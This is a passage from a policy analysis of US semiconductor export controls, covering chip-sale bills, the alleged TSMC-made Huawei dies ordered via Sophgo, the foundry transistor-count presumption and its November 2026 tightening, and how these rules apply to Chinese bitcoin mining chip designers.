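The bill later became a ban on the best chips. Senator Jim Banks, its Senate sponsor, had it added to the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House's version of the defence bill, passed that month, had no comparable provision. Eastland describes the latest text as a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-calibre chips, while Lau and colleagues describe it as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both report that it would also restrict remote access.

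According to Eastland, the ban would not cover the H200. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so at first the act would mainly stop him or a successor from reversing that position.

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring the stock of them. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to install Nvidia software that can report where the processors are. This undermines that argument, although tracking a chip is much easier when its owner cooperates than when a smuggler is trying to hide it.

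Congressional leaders have agreed to attach both bills to the final defence package alongside the MATCH Act. Mint reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the measures. As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the package.

### The case for selling and the case for refusing

Huang argues that American companies should compete in China within security limits, and that a complete ban would speed up Chinese chip development, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). In April he said on a podcast that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also saw merit in keeping Chinese companies reliant on American chips.

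The revenue at stake has so far been small. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's sales that quarter, and total sales had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Rented computing may matter more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. That is true only while demand exceeds supply, so the revenue argument would be much stronger if the AI boom slowed.

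Beijing's conduct is the best evidence for the argument about reliance. To reduce the country's dependence on American technology, it held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted, so it too seems to think that imports slow the domestic industry. But this also shows that Washington cannot keep China reliant on American chips just by offering to sell them, because Beijing can let in enough to relieve a shortage and block the rest to protect Huawei's market.

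Opponents of the sales point to the amount of computing power involved. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if most of the 880,000 approved chips were H200s, full delivery would have provided China with about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong alone would provide about two-thirds of that amount.

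The evidence on military use is more direct than it was in 2022, but still incomplete. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a university closely linked to the Chinese military obtained H200s in October 2026, although the United States had blacklisted it. The January rule's conditions were supposed to prevent this. The department also approved chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Neither fact shows what the chips were used for, and companies such as Tencent have civilian businesses large enough to use all of them.

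The two sides disagree most about timing. As long as Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, refusing to sell H200s leaves Chinese AI developers with less computing power. Huawei benefits later, as its new customers pay for its next designs and write software for its chips. Selling H200s makes more sense if Huawei will soon get past its memory shortage, while refusing makes more sense if the shortage will last or if the next few years of AI development matter most.

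## Sophgo, TSMC and the rule for foundries

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy the best AI chips can rent them abroad, buy them from smugglers, or design its own chip and have a foundry outside China make it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the foundry route as one of three routes to computing power that BIS tried to close in November 2026.

Huawei could not openly use a foreign foundry after US controls cut it off from TSMC in 2020. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then one of Huawei's main AI chips, and found a die that TSMC had made with its 7 nm process. The die closely matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the mining-machine maker Bitmain.

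### The Sophgo order

Bitmain was once among TSMC's most important customers because it bought so much capacity on the newest nodes. Around 2019 it began moving into AI chips and set up several affiliates, including Sophgo. Culpium's *TSMC Planned to Make Bitmain Chips in the US* calls AI chips and bitcoin chips "remarkably similar". The businesses are more alike than the circuits, since both need engineers who can fill an advanced die with arithmetic units and a foundry willing to make it.

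One warning sign had come about three years earlier, when Taiwanese prosecutors investigated Bitmain for allegedly using two front companies to poach engineers and design AI chips, though they deferred prosecution. But the United States had not put Bitmain or Sophgo on the Entity List. In the summer of 2024 TSMC was preparing to make Bitmain chips at its new factory in Arizona, which had $6.6 billion in US government grants. TSMC had already sent the masks there when it dropped the plan. In Culpium's view, TSMC's most senior managers did not know about the plan at first, which is plausible for a company with hundreds of customers and thousands of products.

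The teardown is good evidence that TSMC made the die. The public evidence that Sophgo passed it on is weaker, because Reuters and The Information relied on unnamed sources to identify Sophgo as the customer. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. No court has tested the allegation, but the US government did not need a court ruling to add Sophgo to the Entity List. The Taipei Times reported that it did so on 15 January 2025, along with 24 other Chinese organisations and two in Singapore. The published reasons for some of these listings included a risk of diversion to Huawei.

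In March 2025 CSIS estimated the number of dies at more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues later put it at more than 2.9 million. The higher estimate would be enough for about 1.45 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two dies each. That is nearly as many chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, about four times what Applied Materials later agreed to pay over its shipments to SMIC.

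### What TSMC could have checked

TSMC needed a licence if the dies were going to Huawei, or if they were fast enough to count as controlled AI chips and were going to any company in China. It could not tell from the order alone whether either condition was met, because Sophgo could name itself as the buyer and describe the chip as slower than it was. A foundry also often has no right to analyse a customer's design file.

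The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had anticipated some of this. In October 2023 it told foundries to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a red flag, whatever the customer said about its speed. The red flag had two weaknesses. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090, and the red flag did not cover them. Also, a chip gets its HBM during packaging, which another company may do after the die has left the foundry.

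BIS therefore looked for facts that manufacturers could verify themselves. A foundry knows the node, the transistor density and the die size, and the packaging company knows how many dies go into the finished product. Neither the node nor the transistor count measures how useful a chip is for AI, so a rule based on them will cover many harmless chips. BIS accepted this because a customer can easily lie to a foundry about a chip's speed, but not about the size of a die the foundry makes.

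### The presumption of January 2025

BIS published the new rule on 16 January 2025, and foundries and packaging companies had to comply from 31 January. It applies to logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with any transistor that is not flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume two things:

- that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the upper tier of controlled AI chips
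- that its designer made or marketed it for data centres

Without the second part, a foundry could ship a dense chip under the exclusion for gaming and consumer products, on the customer's word.

The presumption binds only the foundry and the packaging company. A phone maker that buys finished processors can classify them in the normal way. The foundry has to treat the chip as controlled unless it can use one of three ways out, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in Note 1 to 3A090.a:

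1. An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's total processing performance and performance density are below the limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

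The first way depends on BIS trusting the designer, so a chip of any size can qualify. The other two are open to designers BIS knows nothing about, but only for small chips.

#### The transistor limits

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The note gives no figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last until 2029.

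One paragraph of the note is more confusing. Under its wording, foundries should presume that a chip is controlled if the finished product is *below* these limits and no approved designer has vouched for it. Taken literally, this would contradict the second and third ways out. BIS almost certainly intended the opposite, as described in the introduction to the January rule, where the presumption applies to products that exceed the limit or whose count nobody can confirm.

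The foundry estimates the count with a simple formula:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the node × die area

The calculation uses the highest transistor density the node allows, so it usually overestimates the count. BIS regards this as a safe test because a die that passes on the high estimate will also pass on the true count. For close cases, the foundry or packaging company can instead run design-checking software on the chip's layout file, if the customer allows it.

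#### A phone chip and an accelerator

The examples below use the density given earlier for TSMC's N6 process, about 108 million transistors per square millimetre, and about 225 million for its newer N3P. The die sizes are illustrative, except the last, which is the size of Huawei's Ascend die. TSMC made that die on an earlier 7 nm process related to N6, so the last transistor count is only a rough estimate.

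| Product | Density (million per mm²) | Total die area | Approximated count | Below 30 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone chip on N6 | 108 | 100 mm² | 10.8 billion | Yes |
| Phone chip on N3P | 225 | 100 mm² | 22.5 billion | Yes |
| Larger phone chip on N3P | 225 | 140 mm² | 31.5 billion | No |
| Two 250 mm² dies on N6, in one package | 108 | 500 mm² | 54 billion | No |
| Accelerator with one large die on N6 | 108 | 665 mm² | 71.8 billion | No |

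The first two phone chips pass if TSMC or an approved packaging company packages them. The third fails in 2026 under the simple formula, although a count from the layout file might bring it below the limit. If it has no HBM, it will pass in 2027 without further work.

Each of the two 250 mm² dies has 27 billion transistors and would pass on its own. The rule counts the whole package to stop customers from ordering a large processor in pieces. The accelerator's transistor count is more than twice the limit, so only a trusted designer can rebut the presumption for it.

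Sophgo could not have been that designer, because it is Chinese. If the rule had applied to its order, TSMC would have had to seek a licence whatever Sophgo said about the chip, even if TSMC didn't know about Huawei. The rule is much less effective against a customer that orders small dies, has them packaged separately and connects the packages on a circuit board. Such a product would run more slowly and be more awkward to build, but no single package would exceed the limit.

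### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer has passed a review by several US government agencies and appears on a public list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. The reviewing committee considers a company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other firms and the export controls of its home country. The committee may also inspect the company's premises. A refusal creates no new licence requirement, and the company can apply again.

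A company qualifies as an authorised designer without prior review if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of US allies and other members of export control regimes, and has no ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself. The foundry reports to BIS every quarter who the designer is and how many chips it bought. The foundry also fills in a form with questions about the customer, such as whether any party seems to be paying too much or whether a freight company is the final destination, and an unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

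| | Approved designer | Authorised designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | US government committee | Nobody in advance; the company meets the criteria or does not |
| Headquarters | Anywhere except Macau and embargoed countries | Taiwan or Country Groups A:1 and A:5 |
| Ultimate parent in China | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Quarterly reports from the foundry | Not required | Required |
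| How long it lasts | Until BIS changes or withdraws it | Temporary |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed authorised status as a temporary step towards approval. After 31 December 2026, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS originally set the date at 13 April 2026, but moved it back to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extra months to produce about 20 more approved designers.

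A Japanese start-up that loses authorised status can still have a small chip made, because the foundry or an approved packaging company can count the transistors. If the chip has 50 billion transistors, either the start-up needs approval or the foundry needs a licence.

### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for nearly all US chip revenue, did not dispute the rule's aim. Its *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (March 2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since such chips are unlikely to be used to train AI. On N6, this would exempt dies of up to about 93 mm². Because a buyer could combine many of these chips, SIA was willing to exclude chips with HBM or fast connections between dies from the exemption.

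SIA made a similar case for prototypes. Foundries often print designs from several customers on one wafer so that the customers can share the cost, and each customer gets a few hundred dies. SIA suggested exempting up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per batch for each end user. Huawei's 910C chip uses two large dies, so even 600 of them would make only 300 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a large model. But a customer could place repeated orders, so BIS would also need an annual limit.

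SIA also argues that the rule gets the order of work wrong. If the designer has no trusted status, the foundry needs the packaging company's confirmation before shipping it the wafer. But the packaging company has not yet made the finished product, so it cannot count the transistors in it and can only describe the package it plans to make. SIA asked BIS to let foundries ship to approved packaging companies without this confirmation. The change would carry little risk, because the packaging company faces the same presumption when it ships the finished chip.

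Another complaint is that the count can include "dummy" transistors, which designers add to a layout so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. Dummies do no computing, but the simple formula includes the space they take up, and the layout method counts "active and passive" transistors without mentioning dummies. SIA wanted BIS to exclude them. Excluding them would help designers whose chips are just above 30 billion transistors, but the foundry would then have to rely on the design file to tell dummies from working transistors, and BIS had chosen the count partly to avoid that.

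SIA gave no figure for the total cost. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That is hardly enough time to investigate a customer's ownership. BIS argues more convincingly that few foundries can make these chips and that most of their revenue comes from designers in allied countries, who can use the first way out. The burden therefore falls mainly on smaller designers elsewhere, and it became much heavier in November 2026.

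### November 2026: fewer ways out

The rule that restricted rented computing also changed Note 1. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies can no longer rebut the presumption by counting transistors if the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries. These are the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and the five countries that the same rule brought under licensing, which include Singapore and Malaysia. Chips from these designers now need a trusted designer's statement or a licence.

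The two closed routes were open only to chips below the transistor limit. The change does not affect the 72-billion-transistor accelerator in the table, but it matters a great deal for a small phone chip.

| Designer of a 10.8-billion-transistor phone chip | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese company | Designer's statement or transistor count | No change |
| Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Transistor count, or approval | Approval only |
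| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | Transistor count | Foundry needs a licence |
| Company based in China | Transistor count | Foundry needs a licence |

The last two designers cannot become approved or authorised because each has a Chinese parent. The Singapore company can still apply for approval, but cannot be authorised in the meantime.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the change would give the government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the scheme BIS had in mind, in which a Chinese investor sets up a shell company in Southeast Asia, splits an AI processor into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and orders them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan. Barring such companies from relying on the transistor count directly addresses this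 scheme, but it also treats every small designer in Singapore or Malaysia as a possible shell until BIS has reviewed it. According to 이, small designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes. Korean firms could lose work as a result, since Samsung runs a foundry and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

#### A licence tied to the designer

The November rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, for any chip under 3A090.a that a foundry or packaging company ships for a designer who is neither approved nor authorised. The 2025 presumption had relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS was now repealing that rule, and the new requirement preserves part of its effect.

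Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot be authorised because Israel is outside the listed country groups. It expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. The January 2025 text already included the headquarters test, but a foundry that makes an AI chip for an unapproved Israeli company now needs a licence even to send it to a customer in an allied country.

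#### Held shipments

Within days of the rule taking effect, TSMC reportedly paused several shipments while it checked whether Chinese and non-Chinese designers complied. Nikkei Asia reported the pause, and Tom's Hardware covered it in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC had not confirmed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), and nobody has said how many shipments were involved or for how long.

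A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule covered chips for smartphones and self-driving cars as well as data centres. The presumption had applied to 16 nm and 14 nm chips since January 2025, but Tom's Hardware took the rule to be a new extension of the controls to these nodes. It also reported that even chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM were now suspect, a claim that seems to come from the badly worded paragraph in Note 1. For designers in the listed countries, the practical result is much as Tom's Hardware described, because a low transistor count no longer helps them.

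A pause of a few weeks would be consistent with foundries rechecking each customer's location and ultimate parent. The delay could last longer for designers that need approval, because a government committee has to review each one. Morrison Foerster reports a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Chinese designers, including Bitmain, cannot solve the problem by applying for approval. Bitmain's mining chips fall under the presumption when a foundry makes them on an advanced node.

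## Whether the controls reach bitcoin mining machines

A bitcoin mining chip does none of the arithmetic that US rules use to define an AI chip, so it doesn't count as one however fast it runs. But Chinese mining companies depend on foreign foundries, and since 19 November 2026 a foundry such as TSMC has generally needed a US licence to supply them with chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below. Graphics cards, which people use to mine some other cryptocurrencies, are subject to the AI chip limits whatever the buyer uses them for.

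Reuters reported in June 2025 that three Chinese companies, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, built more than 90 percent of the world's bitcoin mining machines. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make most of the advanced chips inside them, and American miners buy many of the finished machines. A ban on shipping mining machines from the United States to China would therefore block almost no trade. The US government can instead regulate the foundries, which depend on American tools, or restrict imports of the machines.

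### Total processing performance of a mining chip

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in 3A090, the export control entry for AI chips, counts only multiply-accumulate operations. SHA-256 has no multiplications, so a mining chip's TPP and performance density are both zero.

This result depends entirely on which operations BIS chose to count. For each attempt at a block, the chip runs the 64-round routine of SHA-256 about twice, and each run takes roughly 600 additions. Suppose a chip makes a trillion attempts a second (1 TH/s), about what one chip in Bitmain's machines of 2024 managed:

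1 trillion attempts × 1,200 additions × 32 bits = 38,400 trillion per second

| What the formula counts | Score of the mining chip | At or above the 4,800 limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply-accumulate operations, as in 3A090 | 0 | No |
| Every 32-bit addition | 38,400 | Yes |

On the second count, a chip smaller than a fingernail would score more than twice the 15,832 of Nvidia's H100. Real mining chips skip some of the additions, but not nearly enough to bring the score below 4,800. A general limit on "operations per second" would therefore have controlled mining chips by accident. The 2022 version of the entry would still have left them out because it also required a fast link to other chips, which mining chips don't need because they only receive short pieces of work and occasionally send back an answer.

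The classification is inferred from the formula rather than taken from a BIS ruling on a mining chip. The inference is fairly safe because training a model requires multiplication, which mining circuits cannot do. The same reasoning applies to the November 2026 limit on rented computing, which adds up the TPP of the chips in a data centre. A site in Malaysia could host 100,000 mining machines for Chinese customers without using any of the 12 million allowance.

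Foundries can apparently recognise the difference too. Culpium's *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* interprets an answer that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave about Chinese customers on a January 2025 earnings call. It takes him to mean that TSMC has the technical skill to tell an AI chip from a mining chip and can help harmless customers get approval. That is plausible if TSMC can examine the design, because a mining chip repeats one small hashing circuit many times and has hardly any memory. But TSMC's judgement alone does not satisfy the foundry rule.

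### The foundry presumption

A foundry must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled AI chip. Mining chips are well inside that range. Culpium reported in 2024 that Bitmain was already getting 5, 4 and 3 nm chips in Taiwan. Until November 2026, Bitmain could rely on the rule's limit of 30 billion transistors per package.

Mining chips are far below the threshold. AI developers want large dies because the parts of a model constantly exchange data. Mining attempts are independent, so a designer can spread them over a hundred or more small chips, which are easier to cool and less likely to contain a defect. Intel's first mining chip, presented in 2022, measured about 14 mm². The table applies the rule's formula to two illustrative die sizes, using the densities given earlier for TSMC's processes.

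| Process | Transistors per mm² | 20 mm² die | 50 mm² die | Die size that reaches 30 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 nm | 138 million | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 217 mm² |
| 3 nm | 225 million | 4.5 billion | 11.3 billion | 133 mm² |

A whole machine may contain several hundred billion transistors, but the rule counts each package separately. Most of these chips would have qualified even for the exemption for chips under 10 billion transistors that the Semiconductor Industry Association requested in 2025. For nearly two years, then, Chinese mining companies could still obtain chips, though the presumption required some paperwork and limited who could package them.

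Under the November rule, designers located in China or Singapore, or with an ultimate parent there, can no longer use the transistor route, according to National Law Review. The table applies the rule to five mining companies. BIS did not name any of the four Asian companies in the rule, so their rows are inferences from where they are based.

| Designer | Headquarters | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
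| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitmain | Beijing | Transistor count | Foundry needs a licence |
| MicroBT | Shenzhen | Transistor count | Foundry needs a licence |
| Canaan | Singapore, with large operations in China | Transistor count or approved status | Approved status, or a licence |
| Bitdeer | Singapore | Transistor count or approved status | Approved status, or a licence |
| Block | United States | Approved status | No change |

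Block, a payments company, also designs mining chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it on the first list of approved designers, alongside Nvidia and Apple. If Block gives its foundry a datasheet showing that a chip is below the performance limits, the foundry can ship the chip without a licence. An identical chip from Bitmain would need one. This part of the rule depends on who designed the chip, because BIS does not trust a Chinese designer's datasheet.

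BIS could grant TSMC, Bitmain's foundry, a licence, and a TPP of zero would be a strong argument for one. However, the January 2026 policy of case-by-case review did not cover chips shipped to China from other countries, which still faced a presumption of denial. TSMC would have to persuade BIS that a chip the rule presumes to be an AI chip is not one.

#### What TSMC has told its customers

TSMC responded by ordering a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November carried by The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips if the chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Samsung has also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a *Financial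 Times* report cited in the article.

The article concerns AI chips and doesn't mention mining. If TSMC applies its guidance to mining chips, as the rule's wording suggests, the offer of 28 nm would be worthless to Bitmain. Its Antminer S7, a 28 nm machine from 2015, used about 250 joules per trillion attempts, while the S21 Pro of 2024 used about 15. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to make a trillion attempts per second for a day costs 30 cents on the old machine and just under 2 cents on the new one.

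Bitdeer had self-mining revenue of $217.5 million in the third quarter and a fleet of 86.4 million TH/s at the end of September, according to The Block's *Bitdeer reports record Q3 revenue as net loss widens to $125.5 million* (2026). That comes to about 3 cents a day per TH/s, or somewhat more allowing for the fleet's growth during the quarter. A modern 28 nm design would improve on the S7, but it would need to be ten times as efficient as that machine just to cover its electricity, so a mining company without an advanced foundry to make its chips has no viable machine to sell.

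#### Whether Bitdeer is a Singapore company

Wu Jihan, who co-founded Bitmain with Micree Zhan, left after a dispute with him and now leads Bitdeer, which is officially based in Singapore. According to Culpium, Bitdeer is probably still Chinese, partly because most of the lawyers on the merger that listed it on the stock market worked in their firms' China practices. That is weak evidence, since a company with Chinese founders and shareholders would hire such lawyers wherever it was based. Former Bitmain executives are major shareholders, which matters more, but the rule depends on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on where its founders came from.

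If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts that Bitdeer is from Singapore, the company can apply for approved status. BIS considers an applicant's history of buying advanced chips and any doubts about its ownership. A long buying history should help Bitdeer, though the ownership question probably won't help. The procedure also fits mining companies badly, because BIS describes applicants for designer status as companies that plan to make chips covered by 3A090.a, and a company that designs only mining chips has no such plans.

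If Bitdeer were found to be really Chinese, it would lose its supply of mining chips and also need a licence for AI chips sent to its data centres almost anywhere outside the United States. Its AI cloud revenue rose from $1.8 million to $20.4 million in a year, according to The Block, and it has about $2.9 billion in contracted revenue still to come. It has secured about 332 megawatts for its AI cloud business, enough for roughly 330,000 H100s at about a kilowatt each.

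### The Arizona plans

After dropping its 2024 plan to make Bitmain chips in Arizona, TSMC planned to make chips for Bitdeer there. In January 2025, the same week that the United States blacklisted Sophgo, Culpium reported that production would start that quarter. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the Bitdeer plan.

Neither plan seems to have broken any rule. The plans also would not have given the customer better technology, since the Arizona plant was producing at the 5 nm node, which Bitmain could already get in Taiwan. Chiang Min-yen of DSET, a research institute in Taipei, saw a pattern of Bitmain and Sophgo using business divisions to get around regulations. Chiang thought TSMC should carefully examine any business with Bitdeer, but acknowledged it was unclear whether Bitdeer had done anything similar.

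American production could matter more now, because the presumption applies when a foundry exports a chip or transfers it abroad. If TSMC made a mining chip in Arizona, and an American company packaged it and installed it in a machine for a miner in Texas, nobody would export anything. As worded, the November rule would not require a licence, even for Bitmain. BIS may not have intended this, and TSMC might be reluctant to test it. Bitmain would have a reason to try, since it announced plans in late 2024 to assemble machines in the United States.

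### Graphics cards

Bitcoin miners gave up graphics cards more than a decade ago because dedicated chips are far more efficient. Ethereum miners used graphics cards until September 2022, when Ethereum stopped relying on mining, and the cards are still suitable for mining a few smaller currencies. Graphics cards can multiply, so 3A090 covers those that are fast enough.

The performance limits apply regardless of the buyer's purpose. A miner in China who wants Nvidia's RTX 4090 faces the same restriction as an AI laboratory, and either could buy the slower RTX 4070 Ti. This is sensible because a buyer can switch a card from mining to running a language model within hours.

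Labelling a chip as a mining product would not necessarily exempt it from the controls. In 2021 Nvidia sold a card for Ethereum miners, the CMP 170HX, that used a cut-down version of the A100's die. Under the present rules, an exporter would have to work out what the remaining circuits can do. Miners who bought ordinary graphics cards before the controls may also own cards that would now need a licence to be sent to China. Reselling them abroad counts as an export.

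### Russia

Sanctions on Russia cover mining hardware, largely regardless of its computing speed. In May 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for Russia to all goods in three chapters of the customs tariff, which include computers and electrical equipment. An American who ships a used mining machine to Siberia therefore needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

In April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned one buyer, BitRiver, which hosts mining machines in Russia, and pointed out that Russian miners depend on imported computer equipment. The US also claims authority under its export rules over many foreign-made chips bound for Russia if American technology went into them. Whether the rules cover a finished machine assembled in China can depend on how customs officials classify it. The rules are also hard to enforce because the seller and the buyer may both be outside the reach of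 American courts.

### MineOne and the customs delays

The best-known US action against Chinese-owned bitcoin mining concerned a land purchase. MineOne, a company ultimately controlled by Chinese nationals, bought a site in Wyoming in June 2022 and installed mining machines there. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses intercontinental nuclear missiles. On 13 May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment and sell the property within 120 days.

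Biden acted under the law on foreign investment, after a review by the committee that screens such purchases. His order mentioned the risk that foreign-made equipment could be used for surveillance, but he objected to that particular owner having it beside a missile base. American miners elsewhere could still buy the same machines.

Customs officers then began to hold up the machines themselves. From late 2024, American buyers reported that shipments of Bitmain's Antminers were stuck at ports, and the delays later spread to other Chinese brands. Reuters reported in March 2025 that officers had held as many as 10,000 machines at one point and had started to release some. The government did not fully explain the delays, but importers heard that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates equipment that emits radio signals, had concerns. Some in the industry suspected that the delays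 were connected to the sanctions on Sophgo.

In November 2025 Bloomberg reported a broader inquiry, led by the Department of Homeland Security, into whether someone in China could use Bitmain's machines to spy or to sabotage the American power grid. Bitmain denied that it could control the machines remotely and said that the earlier detentions had turned up nothing unusual. In 2017 users had found code in Antminer firmware that would have let Bitmain shut machines down remotely. The company called it an unfinished anti-theft feature and removed it.

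Export controls do little to stop Americans from buying Chinese mining machines. If BIS put Bitmain on the Entity List, TSMC would need a licence to supply it, but an American miner could still legally buy Bitmain's Antminer machines. BIS has a separate power to prohibit imports of technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in January 2025 against Chinese software and hardware in internet-connected cars. A ban on Chinese mining machines would fit much better under that power than under the AI chip rules.

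### Whether mining chips should be controlled

#### A way into the foundry

Supporters of a control can point to Bitmain, which was an important TSMC customer for mining chips before its affiliate Sophgo allegedly ordered dies for Huawei. A mining company has an account at the foundry and engineers who know the newest nodes, and a large order from it looks normal.

In early 2025 Culpium argued that TSMC deserved the benefit of the doubt for working with Bitdeer, partly because Wu had left Bitmain over its move into AI and wanted to stick to mining. That argument looks weaker now, given Bitdeer's AI cloud business. But renting out Nvidia chips is very different from designing AI chips for Huawei, and no clear link between Bitdeer and Huawei was known at the time.

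The alleged Sophgo order is also weaker support for controlling mining chips than it seems. The dies in Huawei's processor measured about 665 mm², while a mining die might measure 20 mm². If the original 2025 presumption had been in force, it would have stopped the Huawei dies but allowed a mining die of that size. BIS closed the transistor route mainly because a customer could divide an AI processor into parts below the limit. A mining chip would not be useful as one of those parts, so exempting chips that cannot multiply would reopen little of the gap, provided TSMC could inspect a chip's design to confirm that it cannot multiply.

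#### The use of scarce wafers

Mining chips also take up advanced foundry capacity. Bitdeer's fleet grew by 51.4 million TH/s in the year to September 2026. If all of that growth came from 20 mm² chips running at 1 TH/s each, it would have taken about 51 million chips. Roughly 3,400 of them fit on a wafer, so that would have required about 15,000 wafers. The same wafers could hold some 950,000 dies the size of an H100's, before losses to defects.

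The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires sellers exporting H200 AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't divert foundry capacity from American customers. It would be odd to apply that concern to H200s but not to the chips in Antminer bitcoin mining machines, which also use foundry capacity.

Yet freeing the wafers would not produce a million more AI chips, because AI chips, unlike mining chips, also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Only three firms make the memory at the required level, and TSMC dominates the packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes both as bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips.

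The two kinds of chip don't always compete for the same wafers either, although they do once a process matures. According to company insiders cited by Culpium, miners have bought wafers regardless of yield, which makes them especially valuable customers for a foundry when a process is new and has many defects. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula used earlier for Huawei's chips gives 90 percent for a 20 mm² die and less than 2 percent for an 814 mm² one. Miners can therefore buy wafers that an AI chip designer could not use, and the foundry learns from making them. Korean media reported that Samsung's first 3 nm customer, in 2022, was a Chinese designer of mining chips.

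#### Orders for SMIC

This learning effect is also the best argument against cutting off Chinese mining companies. The first 7 nm chip that TechInsights identified from SMIC, in 2022, came from a bitcoin mining machine. Mining chips suited a factory trying out a difficult process without EUV, because the dies were small and needed little memory. If Bitmain and MicroBT can no longer use TSMC or Samsung, SMIC is the obvious alternative. Their orders would give SMIC money and practice, much as Khan and Flynn feared when they argued for continued chip sales to China.

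SMIC has limited capacity, though. Estimates of China's output at 7 nm and below range from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, and Huawei, Cambricon and the phone business all want a share. An order like the one calculated for Bitdeer would use about 1,250 wafers a month, or 3 to 6 percent of that output. Bitmain is much larger and could need several times as many. Huawei could not use those wafers for Ascend chips, at least until SMIC expanded. Mining orders could therefore help or hurt Chinese AI, because they would help SMIC in the long run but might slow Huawei in the meantime. The MATCH Act would reduce the long-run benefit by making it harder for SMIC to buy and maintain chipmaking equipment.

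#### The cost to American miners

American miners warn that restrictions would cut them off from equipment they can't easily buy elsewhere. How much this would hurt them depends on where the restriction applies. Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of new coins on average however many machines take part, so a miner's income depends on its share of the world's total computing power. If a foundry control kept new Antminers from everyone, American miners would keep roughly their current share and could run their old machines for longer. Companies hoping to expand would lose, as would anyone whose machines were already worn out.

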